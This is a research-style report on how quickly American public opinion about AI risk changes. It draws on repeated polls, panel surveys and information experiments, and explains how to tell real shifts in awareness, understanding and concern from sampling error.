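# How fast the public forms opinions about AI risk

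## What it means for public opinion to move, and what could set its speed

Public opinion about AI risk is what people outside the field have heard about the harm artificial intelligence (AI) could do, how much it worries them, and what they want governments to do about it. The harms range from lost jobs and weaker privacy to human extinction, which some researchers and heads of AI companies think could happen if people lost control of very capable systems. American pollsters have asked about these things regularly since about 2021, and some of their results seem hard to reconcile. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet in a 2026 poll from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 1% named the advance of computers or technology as the country's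 most important problem.

Both figures can be right, because someone can think AI might kill everyone and still talk about prices when a stranger asks what is wrong with the country. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports roughly this pattern in a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI among their top two issues. So more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI.

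How fast opinion moves matters because a society needs time to notice a danger, argue about it and pass laws, and it may have less time if AI advances faster. Whether that would leave the public unprepared depends on whether opinion speeds up along with the technology.

### Six things that "public opinion" can mean

Awareness means having heard of a technology or a risk, regardless of how much one knows about it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) uses the usual question, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" In February 2026, 48% answered "a lot", up from 26% in December 2022. Awareness can spread in days because one news story is enough, and it seldom falls because people don't usually forget having heard of something. It also stops growing once nearly everyone has heard, and only 3% in the survey had heard nothing at all.

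Understanding means holding roughly correct beliefs about what a technology can do and how it could cause harm. Pollsters can't measure it by asking people whether they understand. In the summer of 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 adults whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. They averaged 48% correct, although 59% said they understood the basics. Understanding takes more effort than awareness, and it can also go out of date, because a belief about what chatbots can do that was correct in 2023 may be wrong now.

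Concern here means telling a pollster that a risk worries you. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report on a question that comes close to measuring this. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned than excited. People can say they are worried without understanding the risk, and saying so takes no effort, so concern could rise after a single alarming week and might fall again after a quiet month.

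Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything a person cares about. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offers no list of answers, so the replies show what is already on people's minds. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) instead used maxdiff, in which respondents repeatedly pick the most and least important issues from short lists. In March 2026 AI ranked 30th of 40 issues, though it was gaining importance faster than any other. Because salience is relative, a war or a jump in prices can push AI down the ranking even if people are just as worried about it as before.

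Policy preference is support for or opposition to a measure that a pollster describes. A Quinnipiac University poll asked whether companies that develop AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 86% were in favour. Many of them may have had no view until they were asked. People can support a reasonable-sounding rule as soon as they hear it described, so this kind of support is a poor guide to how they would react once opponents had described the drawbacks.

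Political demand is pressure that politicians feel through votes, campaigns, protest, donations or letters. Polls can measure it only indirectly. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters can say this without giving up anything else they want, which voting on the issue would require. Candidates' behaviour is better evidence. Gizmodo reported a Washington Post count in which 40% of races had candidates who listed AI and data centres (the buildings full of computers on which AI runs) as issues on their websites. Demand also depends on organisers, money and election dates, so it can lag well behind public concern or arrive all at once.

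People don't move through these six in a fixed order. Someone can favour strict regulation while knowing almost nothing about how AI works, and an expert can understand the risks well but never write to a politician.

### Exposure, elapsed time and reaction lag

Direct exposure to a technology could move any of these measures. People have direct exposure when they use the technology, work or live beside it, or suffer harm from it. Examples include a nurse whose hospital brings in an AI scheduling tool and a family with a data centre at the end of their road. Second-hand exposure, which could also move these measures, is learning about a technology through news, warnings, arguments or political leaders. It includes elite cues, which are signals from politicians, experts or company leaders about what their followers should think. People can only have second-hand exposure to the harm of extinction,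 since it hasn't happened.

The other candidate for what could set the speed of opinion change is elapsed time, which stands for slow processes that continue whether or not there is any news. People think a question over, get used to a technology, or lose interest in it. Average opinion can also change as young adults enter the population and older people die, which demographers call cohort replacement.

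Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the data.

| If this drives opinion | Opinion should change | The change should be largest among |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure | as use, nearby construction or harm spreads, even when there is little news | users, neighbours and victims |
| Second-hand exposure | after bursts of news or warnings, perhaps fading when the coverage does | people who follow the news or trust whoever gave the warning, whether or not they use the technology |
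| Elapsed time | gradually, at a similar rate in eventful and quiet years | no group with special exposure; under cohort replacement the average shifts although individuals keep their views |

Any exposure also has a reaction lag, the calendar time between the exposure and the change in opinion it causes. If someone starts using a chatbot in January and only begins to worry about it in June, a pollster who calls in March will find no effect. If many people react that slowly, and at different speeds, average worry will rise slowly for years after the exposure, which will look very much like an effect of elapsed time itself.

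The patterns are easier to separate in a table than on a chart because AI use and AI news have both grown over time since 2021, so almost any explanation fits a rising line. Comparing people with more and less exposure on the same date is more informative, but people choose whether to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the United States to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may have reassured the heavy users, or people who disliked AI may have avoided it, in which case the gap would not show how use affects opinion. Surveying the same people before and after they start using AI would provide better evidence, though something else could have changed their opinions in between.

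Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, two analysts at The Argument, hold a fairly strong version of the exposure view. They think the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can shift quickly once the danger becomes real to them. Jain compares this to abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular but gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer for it. If the same is true of AI, the public could react very quickly once exposed, despite years of flat polling, because the exposure that counts has barely begun. This also makes the theory hard to test in advance.

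### How pollsters measure change

Most evidence of change comes from repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. Using this method, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. This 14-point rise is a net change. It could mean that 14% of adults changed their minds, or that 30% moved one way and 16% the other, and a repeated cross-section can't distinguish these cases.

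A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so it can measure how their opinions change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's pollsters interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and reached 1,241 of them again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. When Annenberg compared the two full samples, the rise was 11.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. When it compared each person's two answers, the rise was 12.5 points and the interval narrowed to between 9.0 and 16.1, because chance differences between the samples no longer affected the estimate.

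Opposition rose by 11 points among non-users and by 12 among both light and heavy users, so AI use is very unlikely to have caused the rise. Four months is also far too short for cohort replacement to explain it. Of the explanations above, that leaves news, campaigning or nearby construction, and these figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

Panels also pick up changes in individual opinion that totals don't show. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly hardly changed between the two waves (42%, then 39%, well within sampling error). Yet the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to everyone else. Many people had changed their answers, in directions that roughly cancelled out. Some of this is real change, and some is people with weak opinions picking a slightly different answer on a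 different day. But panels lose members, and being questioned about AI every few months may lead those who remain to pay it more attention than the general public does.

Long series of either kind are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI provide only a single snapshot. Reading snapshots from different pollsters as a trend is usually misleading because the questions are worded differently.

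Answers to questions about human survival depend on the wording. In the same month as the Quinnipiac poll, the London firm Public First asked Americans, for *Politico*, how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% put it at moderate or higher, but only 37% called it significant or almost certain. YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI in particular, and found that 41% were concerned that one would end the human race. These results don't contradict each other, because a person can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it probable.

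Answer options matter as much. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who chose the pause in the Public First poll would probably have chosen a milder option if they had been given one.

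Even a single pollster can change the wording of a question between surveys. Pew Research Center used to begin its question about awareness of AI with a sentence explaining what AI is, but dropped that sentence in 2026. The share of respondents who said they had heard "a lot" about AI went from 47% in 2025 to 48% in 2026, but they were answering slightly different questions in the two years.

Pollsters also differ in whom they question (all adults or registered voters), how they find them and how they weight the answers. Annenberg uses a randomly recruited panel, while the Rutgers team used an online sample with quotas for characteristics such as age and region. Even so, pollsters often get similar results when they ask similar questions. In February, 63% of respondents told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and an October AP-NORC poll, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans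 think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found almost the same share. The safest evidence of change still comes from one pollster repeating a question in the same words.

### When a difference is larger than chance

Even then, two random samples from an unchanged public will give slightly different results. The margin of error for the difference between two independent polls, at the usual 95% level, is

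margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving an answer in each poll, as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people questioned. Each fraction is the sampling variance of one poll. The variances add up because both polls contribute luck of their own, and the square root turns the sum back into the units of the percentages. The multiplier 1.96 covers the middle 95% of a normal distribution, the bell curve that sampling errors closely follow.

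Suppose 40% of 1,000 people say they are worried one year, and 44% of another 1,000 say so the next. The sampling variances of the two polls are 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.000240 and 0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000 = 0.000246. Their sum is 0.000486, and its square root is about 0.022. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error for the change of 0.043, or 4.3 points. The 4-point rise is slightly smaller than this, so it may be sampling error. A reader who looked only at each poll's own margin, about 3 points, would have taken it for a real change.

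The formula assumes simple random samples, but real polls need weighting to match the population. Weighting increases the variance of a poll's estimates by a factor called the design effect. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator for such comparisons, lets users include it. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer wave. The margin grows by the square root of that, about 1.29, so the 4.3 points in the example would become 5.6.

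Changes in opinion are harder to detect in small groups. Pew Research Center gives the example of a poll subgroup of about 160 people, where the margin of error on a single percentage is 8 points. Annenberg's summer wave had 213 adults under 30. If two polls each include 200 young adults and opinion is split nearly evenly, a change has to exceed about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and weighting raises that threshold.

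## Awareness and understanding: how fast they spread, and whether learning changes minds

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to attract a mass audience, at the end of November 2022. In 2022, 85% of US adults had already heard or read at least a little about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), so awareness has grown since then mostly through people moving from "a little" to "a lot". The table shows these figures alongside the share who have used ChatGPT, from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

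| Year | Heard "a lot" about AI | Heard "a little" about AI | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 59% | – |
| 2023 | 33% | 56% | 18% |
| 2024 | 40% | 53% | 23% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 34% |
| 2026 | 48% | 48% | 44% |

The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points from each survey to the next until 2025, and then by only 1, although the question's wording changed before the last survey. ChatGPT use rose slowly at first, by 5 points, and then faster, by 11 and 10. If people learned about AI mainly by using it, awareness should have sped up too, so news and conversation probably spread awareness first and use followed. The steady rise is also consistent with awareness simply growing over time, but yearly surveys can't show whether it climbed smoothly or jumped after particular events.

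Wording also affects the figures on use. Until 2025 the pollsters asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" In 2026 they asked whether people "ever use" several chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 could say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the change has probably hidden some growth. The share using any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the wording of that question changed in a similar way. About a quarter of adults now use a chatbot daily.

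Awareness of chatbots took longer to spread than awareness of AI. More than two years after ChatGPT's release, 20% of American adults had still heard nothing about it, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025). The share who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in February 2026. Americans seem to have heard more about AI than people elsewhere. In a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% had heard a lot about AI and 14% had heard nothing, according to HispanicAd's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025).

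People can hear a lot about AI without learning much. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of people's browsing. About six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary, but they seldom opened anything that discussed AI in depth.

### What people know about how AI works

Polls differ on whether Americans feel more knowledgeable about AI than they used to. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, up from 64% in 2024. But in Quinnipiac University polls, the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026. The dates and answer options differ, so both results could be accurate. People may also be judging themselves against a rising standard. Someone who mastered a chatbot in 2024 could remember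 all of it two years later and still feel less knowledgeable, because there is more to know.

Factual tests are a better guide. People averaged 48% on the Rutgers test, and another survey also had discouraging results. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research questioned 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed their published data. It found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 39% knew that chatbots learn to write from huge amounts of existing text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules for how to write. Asked what a chatbot does as it answers, 28% correctly chose guessing which words should come next, and 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database.

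Regular users did no better on that last question, with 27% answering correctly. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know that chatbots can make things up (52% against 49%), though a gap that small could be due to chance. Frequent users did better on how AI learns, but so did college graduates, so education may partly explain the link with use. It seems people can use a chatbot for years without learning how it works.

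The test is a bit harsh. By 2025 many chatbots could search the web, so someone who pictured a chatbot looking things up wasn't entirely wrong. People also don't need to know how AI works to notice that it is doing a colleague's job. The belief that programmers write the rules matters more for judging the largest risks. Researchers worry about losing control of AI partly because its behaviour comes from training, not from rules someone wrote. People who think programmers wrote the rules would reasonably expect them to find and delete a bad one.

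### What people think AI can do

In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share answering "worse" fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice, and hardly changed for recommending whom to hire. Most of the movement was towards "about as well". The share answering "better" rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. Americans still rated AI below people on every task that appeared in both surveys.

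These changes are small for a three-year period in which AI went from writing passable essays to doing hours of skilled work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the record at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public seems to have missed how fast AI was improving in general, though it isn't necessarily wrong about any particular task, since skill at software doesn't guarantee good medical advice.

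Whether Americans think AI is better than people depends a lot on the kind of thinking involved. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) found that in July 2026, 44% thought AI was better at questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% thought AI was better and 28% thought it was worse, although AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad a year earlier. On creativity, more people favoured humans. Frequent users were more likely to favour AI on all three. Rainie's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) found that in early 2025, 49% of people who used language models (the systems behind chatbots) thought the models were smarter than they were themselves.

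Fewer people expect AI to overtake humanity as a whole. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports on an October 2025 Yahoo poll in which 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is also right, at least one in ten respondents must have expected AI to destroy humanity without ever becoming smarter than humans. These beliefs are compatible, since people could use a less intelligent machine to do terrible things. The overlap could also come from respondents answering each question without considering whether their answers fit together.

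The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Over nine months, from the summer of 2025 to the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between the public and the experts therefore widened from 0.68 to 0.81.

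Respondents to the same survey forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a three-hour task, a length Mythos exceeded before the survey closed.

The pattern extends beyond software. Across the panel's first three rounds in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. These figures may understate the difference, because the institute recruited its public sample mostly from especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier study in which specialists and superforecasters underestimated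 progress on three standard tests of AI. When experts underestimate progress and the public expects even less, the public's forecasts are likely to be less accurate.

AI experts are considerably more optimistic about AI than the public, so people wouldn't necessarily worry more if they knew what experts know. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites Pew surveys in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected it to be good for how people do their jobs. But people who dislike a technology rarely make a career of it, so the experts may have been optimistic before they learned about AI. To find out what effect learning has, researchers have to give people information and see whether their opinions change.

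### Experiments with information

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same survey questions before and after the event.

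The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer crossed from the 40–60% range into the 60–80% range, which doesn't imply a rise of 20 points. If each answer counts as the midpoint of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 chose the same range.

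People who had heard less about the arguments before that evening moved more.

| Had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing.) The four groups began with similar estimates, so a high starting point doesn't explain why the well-informed group's estimates stayed about the same. They had probably already considered most of what Soares told them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* reports a similar result among AI experts who read articles about AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

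The Harvard result is still weak evidence about the public. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title aren't typical, and 93% of them already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The matched sample leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people in the room. No comparison group heard a different lecture, so some of the increase could come from politeness towards a speaker who had just argued for a high number and who co-wrote the study. The main weakness is that the second survey took place the same evening, so nobody knows whether the increase lasted.

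In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs studies and publishes tools for better reasoning, tested whether reading more about the dangers of AI makes people more concerned. Its researchers recruited 403 Americans online and showed them 16 worries about AI, from low-quality content and job losses to superintelligence and suffering AIs. A randomly chosen half read a single sentence on each worry, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Everyone rated their general concern before and after reading. Travis M., in *Study Report*, found that the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points more than the single sentences alone did, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be chance. He concludes that more detail about the dangers doesn't meaningfully increase concern.

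That is a stronger conclusion than the data allow. Both halves read about all 16 worries, so the comparison shows what extra detail adds, and can't show what it does to learn of a worry for the first time. The sample is also small. Three quarters of participants had an average concern above 2, and the median was 2.63, which in a roughly bell-shaped distribution implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. The margin of error for the difference between the two halves is then about

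1.96 × 0.9 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.18

so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3. An effect of 0.3 from a few paragraphs would be quite respectable.

A much larger set of experiments found effects of about that size. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three randomised experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read none. Compared with the control group, people who read the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. On a 1-to-10 scale the rise was 0.31 points,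 which is smaller relative to the scale and was no longer significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. Participants continued to rate the immediate risks as more likely than the existential ones, whatever they had read. So five headlines can slightly shift a belief about extinction without changing how people rank their worries. This may help explain why AI remains so low on most people's lists of concerns despite a great deal of coverage.

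None of these three teams reports surveying its participants again weeks later. Research on other subjects suggests that some of the effect would last. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read opinion pieces on American policy and could still detect the effects a month later. AI may differ because people hear about it constantly, and the next story could reinforce an argument or overshadow it.

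### Nanotechnology and the worry that information divides people

Public awareness of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, spread much more slowly. Peter D. Hart Research Associates polled Americans for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research programme, and found that roughly seven in ten had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology in both 2006 and 2009. Manufacturers were already putting nanomaterials in sunscreens and clothing, but this did little for awareness because people didn't know they were exposed. Some AI is equally easy to miss, and 10% of Americans told Pew Research Center in 2026 that they weren't sure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of their search results. But a chatbot is much harder to overlook than an ingredient in sunscreen, which is probably one reason awareness of AI has spread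 faster.

The few people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, so some researchers expected support to grow as awareness spread. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans. One group judged the risks and benefits after reading no more than a short definition. Another first read two balanced paragraphs, one about possible benefits and one about risks. The researchers also measured participants' values, meaning how far they favoured hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility.

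People who had not read the paragraphs judged nanotechnology much alike, whatever their values. Among those who read the same paragraphs, people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom became more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility became more likely to think the opposite. Kahan and colleagues argue that people take from new information whatever fits their existing outlook on business, regulation and authority. If so, the earlier link between knowledge and support would have arisen because people who like new technology read more about nanotechnology.

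There are good reasons to doubt that learning about a subject usually polarises people, though if it did so with AI, teaching the public would produce two angry camps and no agreement about what to do. Americans never divided politically over nanotechnology, so a division that appears in an experiment may not appear in the country, at least while politicians and campaigners leave the subject alone. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) draws on a large collection of survey experiments in which people read arguments or evidence about political questions. Groups that started far apart nearly always moved in the same direction and by similar amounts. Even people who disliked the message moved towards it, and they hardly ever became more hostile.

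The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile because the experiments used different kinds of messages. Most of Coppock's experiments used messages that argue for one side, which move everyone in the same direction. Kahan's participants read about benefits and risks together, so they had to decide which mattered more, and their values influenced that decision. News about AI includes plenty about both benefits and risks. Coppock's evidence is the better guide to the effect of a single warning, but Kahan's may be more relevant to how people respond when they first encounter a whole debate.

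So far there is little sign of a general political split over AI. In the Clearer Thinking data, political outlook didn't predict overall concern, although conservatives were a little less worried about inequality and discrimination. But Pew Research Center found that between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president in that period explains this better than anything people could have learned about AI.

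The messenger can also divide people. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes tests in which participants reacted to a message as it played. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for those policies may not need to persuade people about extinction first.

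## Concern about AI since 2021: a quick rise, a plateau, and a later rise among the young

The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, and it has barely changed in the three years since. Pew Research Center surveys put it at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026 (McClain and Park).

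Calculating how fast opinion changed requires the exact survey dates. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 adults on 12–18 December 2022, and Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports a survey of 11,201 adults conducted from 31 July to 6 August 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, lists the dates of the next two surveys. Each interval in the table runs from the middle of one survey to the middle of the next.

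| Interval | Months | Change in "more concerned" | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2023 | 7.6 | +14 | +1.8 |
| August 2023 to August 2024 | 12.4 | −1 | −0.1 |
| August 2024 to June 2025 | 9.9 | −1 | −0.1 |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | 12.4 | +2 | +0.2 |

Concern showed no net change over the 35 months after the jump. The jump was too large to be due to chance, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points before accounting for weighting. The 2-point rise in the last year is within its margin of error of about 2.2 points, so it may be due to chance.

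The 1.8 points a month is an average, and concern may have risen much faster for a few weeks. It probably didn't jump as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the December survey took place two weeks after the release and found concern only a point higher than in 2021. What people did or heard in the following months mattered more. News seems a more likely cause than use, since only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by 2023. A slow, steady process fits the series badly, because concern rose 14 points in eight months and then stopped rising for almost three years.

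The jump may also overstate how much people's feelings changed. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%, so most of the net movement came from the middle. Going from "equally" to "more concerned" may take only a slight change of feeling. The question also doesn't measure how strongly people lean towards concern. Someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is losing sleep in 2026 would give the same answer both times, so worry could have deepened during the plateau.

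Greater awareness alone doesn't explain the jump. Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned rose by 16 points, to 47%, among people who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. The share who had heard a lot grew by 7 points over the same months, but that group was the less worried one both times. If each group had kept its December views, this growth would have lowered national concern by about half a point. Concern may have risen within both groups because what people were hearing about AI had changed.

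### Younger and older adults since 2023

The national share of people more concerned than excited about AI has stayed level since 2023, largely because changes in two age groups cancelled out. The figures are from McClain and Park.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change 2022–23 | Change 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +13 | +13 |
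| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +14 | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | +16 | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | +16 | −2 |

In the first jump, concern rose by similar amounts in every age group. It then stayed between 56% and 61% among people aged 65 and over, rose another 13 points among adults under 30, and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Under-30s are roughly a fifth of American adults and the 50–64 group roughly a quarter, so the later rise added about 2.6 points to the national average and the fall subtracted about 3.

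Concern among under-30s later rose more slowly than in the earlier jump, gaining 16 points in 22 months from a low of 39% in August 2024, or 0.7 points a month. If about a tenth of those surveyed were under 30, the margin of error for a change between two recent surveys is around 9 points after weighting. The 8-point rise in the last year could be chance, but the full 16-point rise is well outside the margin. New 18-year-olds joining the group can't explain most of that rise either. The share of under-30s who are more excited than concerned also fell, from 25% in 2021 to 11% now.

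Concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen in every survey since 2023, but this has received much less attention. They may have got used to AI or found uses for it, though it would then be odd that people a few years older didn't do the same.

### Harm or good: a series with a dip

A second American series follows a different pattern. In surveys with Bentley University, Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

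Both series can be right because they measure different things. Pew Research Center asks how people feel about AI's *increased* use, which prompts them to think about where AI is heading. Gallup asks people to judge what AI does. Someone who had found a chatbot useful by 2025, and had seen none of the disasters they feared, could reasonably move from "more harm" to "equal amounts" and remain uneasy about the future.

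The middle option is also more popular in the Gallup surveys. In 2026, 52% told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 37% told Pew Research Center that they were equally concerned and excited. With so many people near the dividing line, a small change in how they weigh harm against good can move many of them across it. The two organisations also question different people at different times of year, which could account for a few points. The two series differ mainly in the size of their swings, since both fell between 2023 and 2025 (Pew's by 2 points and Gallup's by 9) and both rose in 2026 (by 2 and 8).

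The share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 43% in 2023 to about 30% in 2025, then risen to about 37% in 2026. So young adults were already turning against AI while older adults were, on balance, still warming to it. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

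The Quinnipiac University Poll supports the idea that public opinion of AI generally worsened after early 2025. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%, about a point a month. The share who thought it would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. The question about daily life has no middle option, which helps explain why its figures are higher than Gallup's. On that question, the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the rise may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

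### A Swiss survey before and after ChatGPT

In the American series, the last survey before the jump came two weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) has a cleaner baseline because its first survey came before the release. That survey covered 1,514 adults in Switzerland in January and February 2022, and the second covered 1,488 in July and August 2023. A polling company set quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers to match the population on those characteristics, education and political orientation.

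Everyone read the same description of AI, which told them to think of systems already in use and their obvious further developments, and to leave out machines that surpass human intelligence. They then considered seven decisions that an AI system might make:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing job applicants to interview
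- ending a course of medical treatment
- releasing a prisoner.

For each one, they rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for AI to decide, and chose how much control people should keep.

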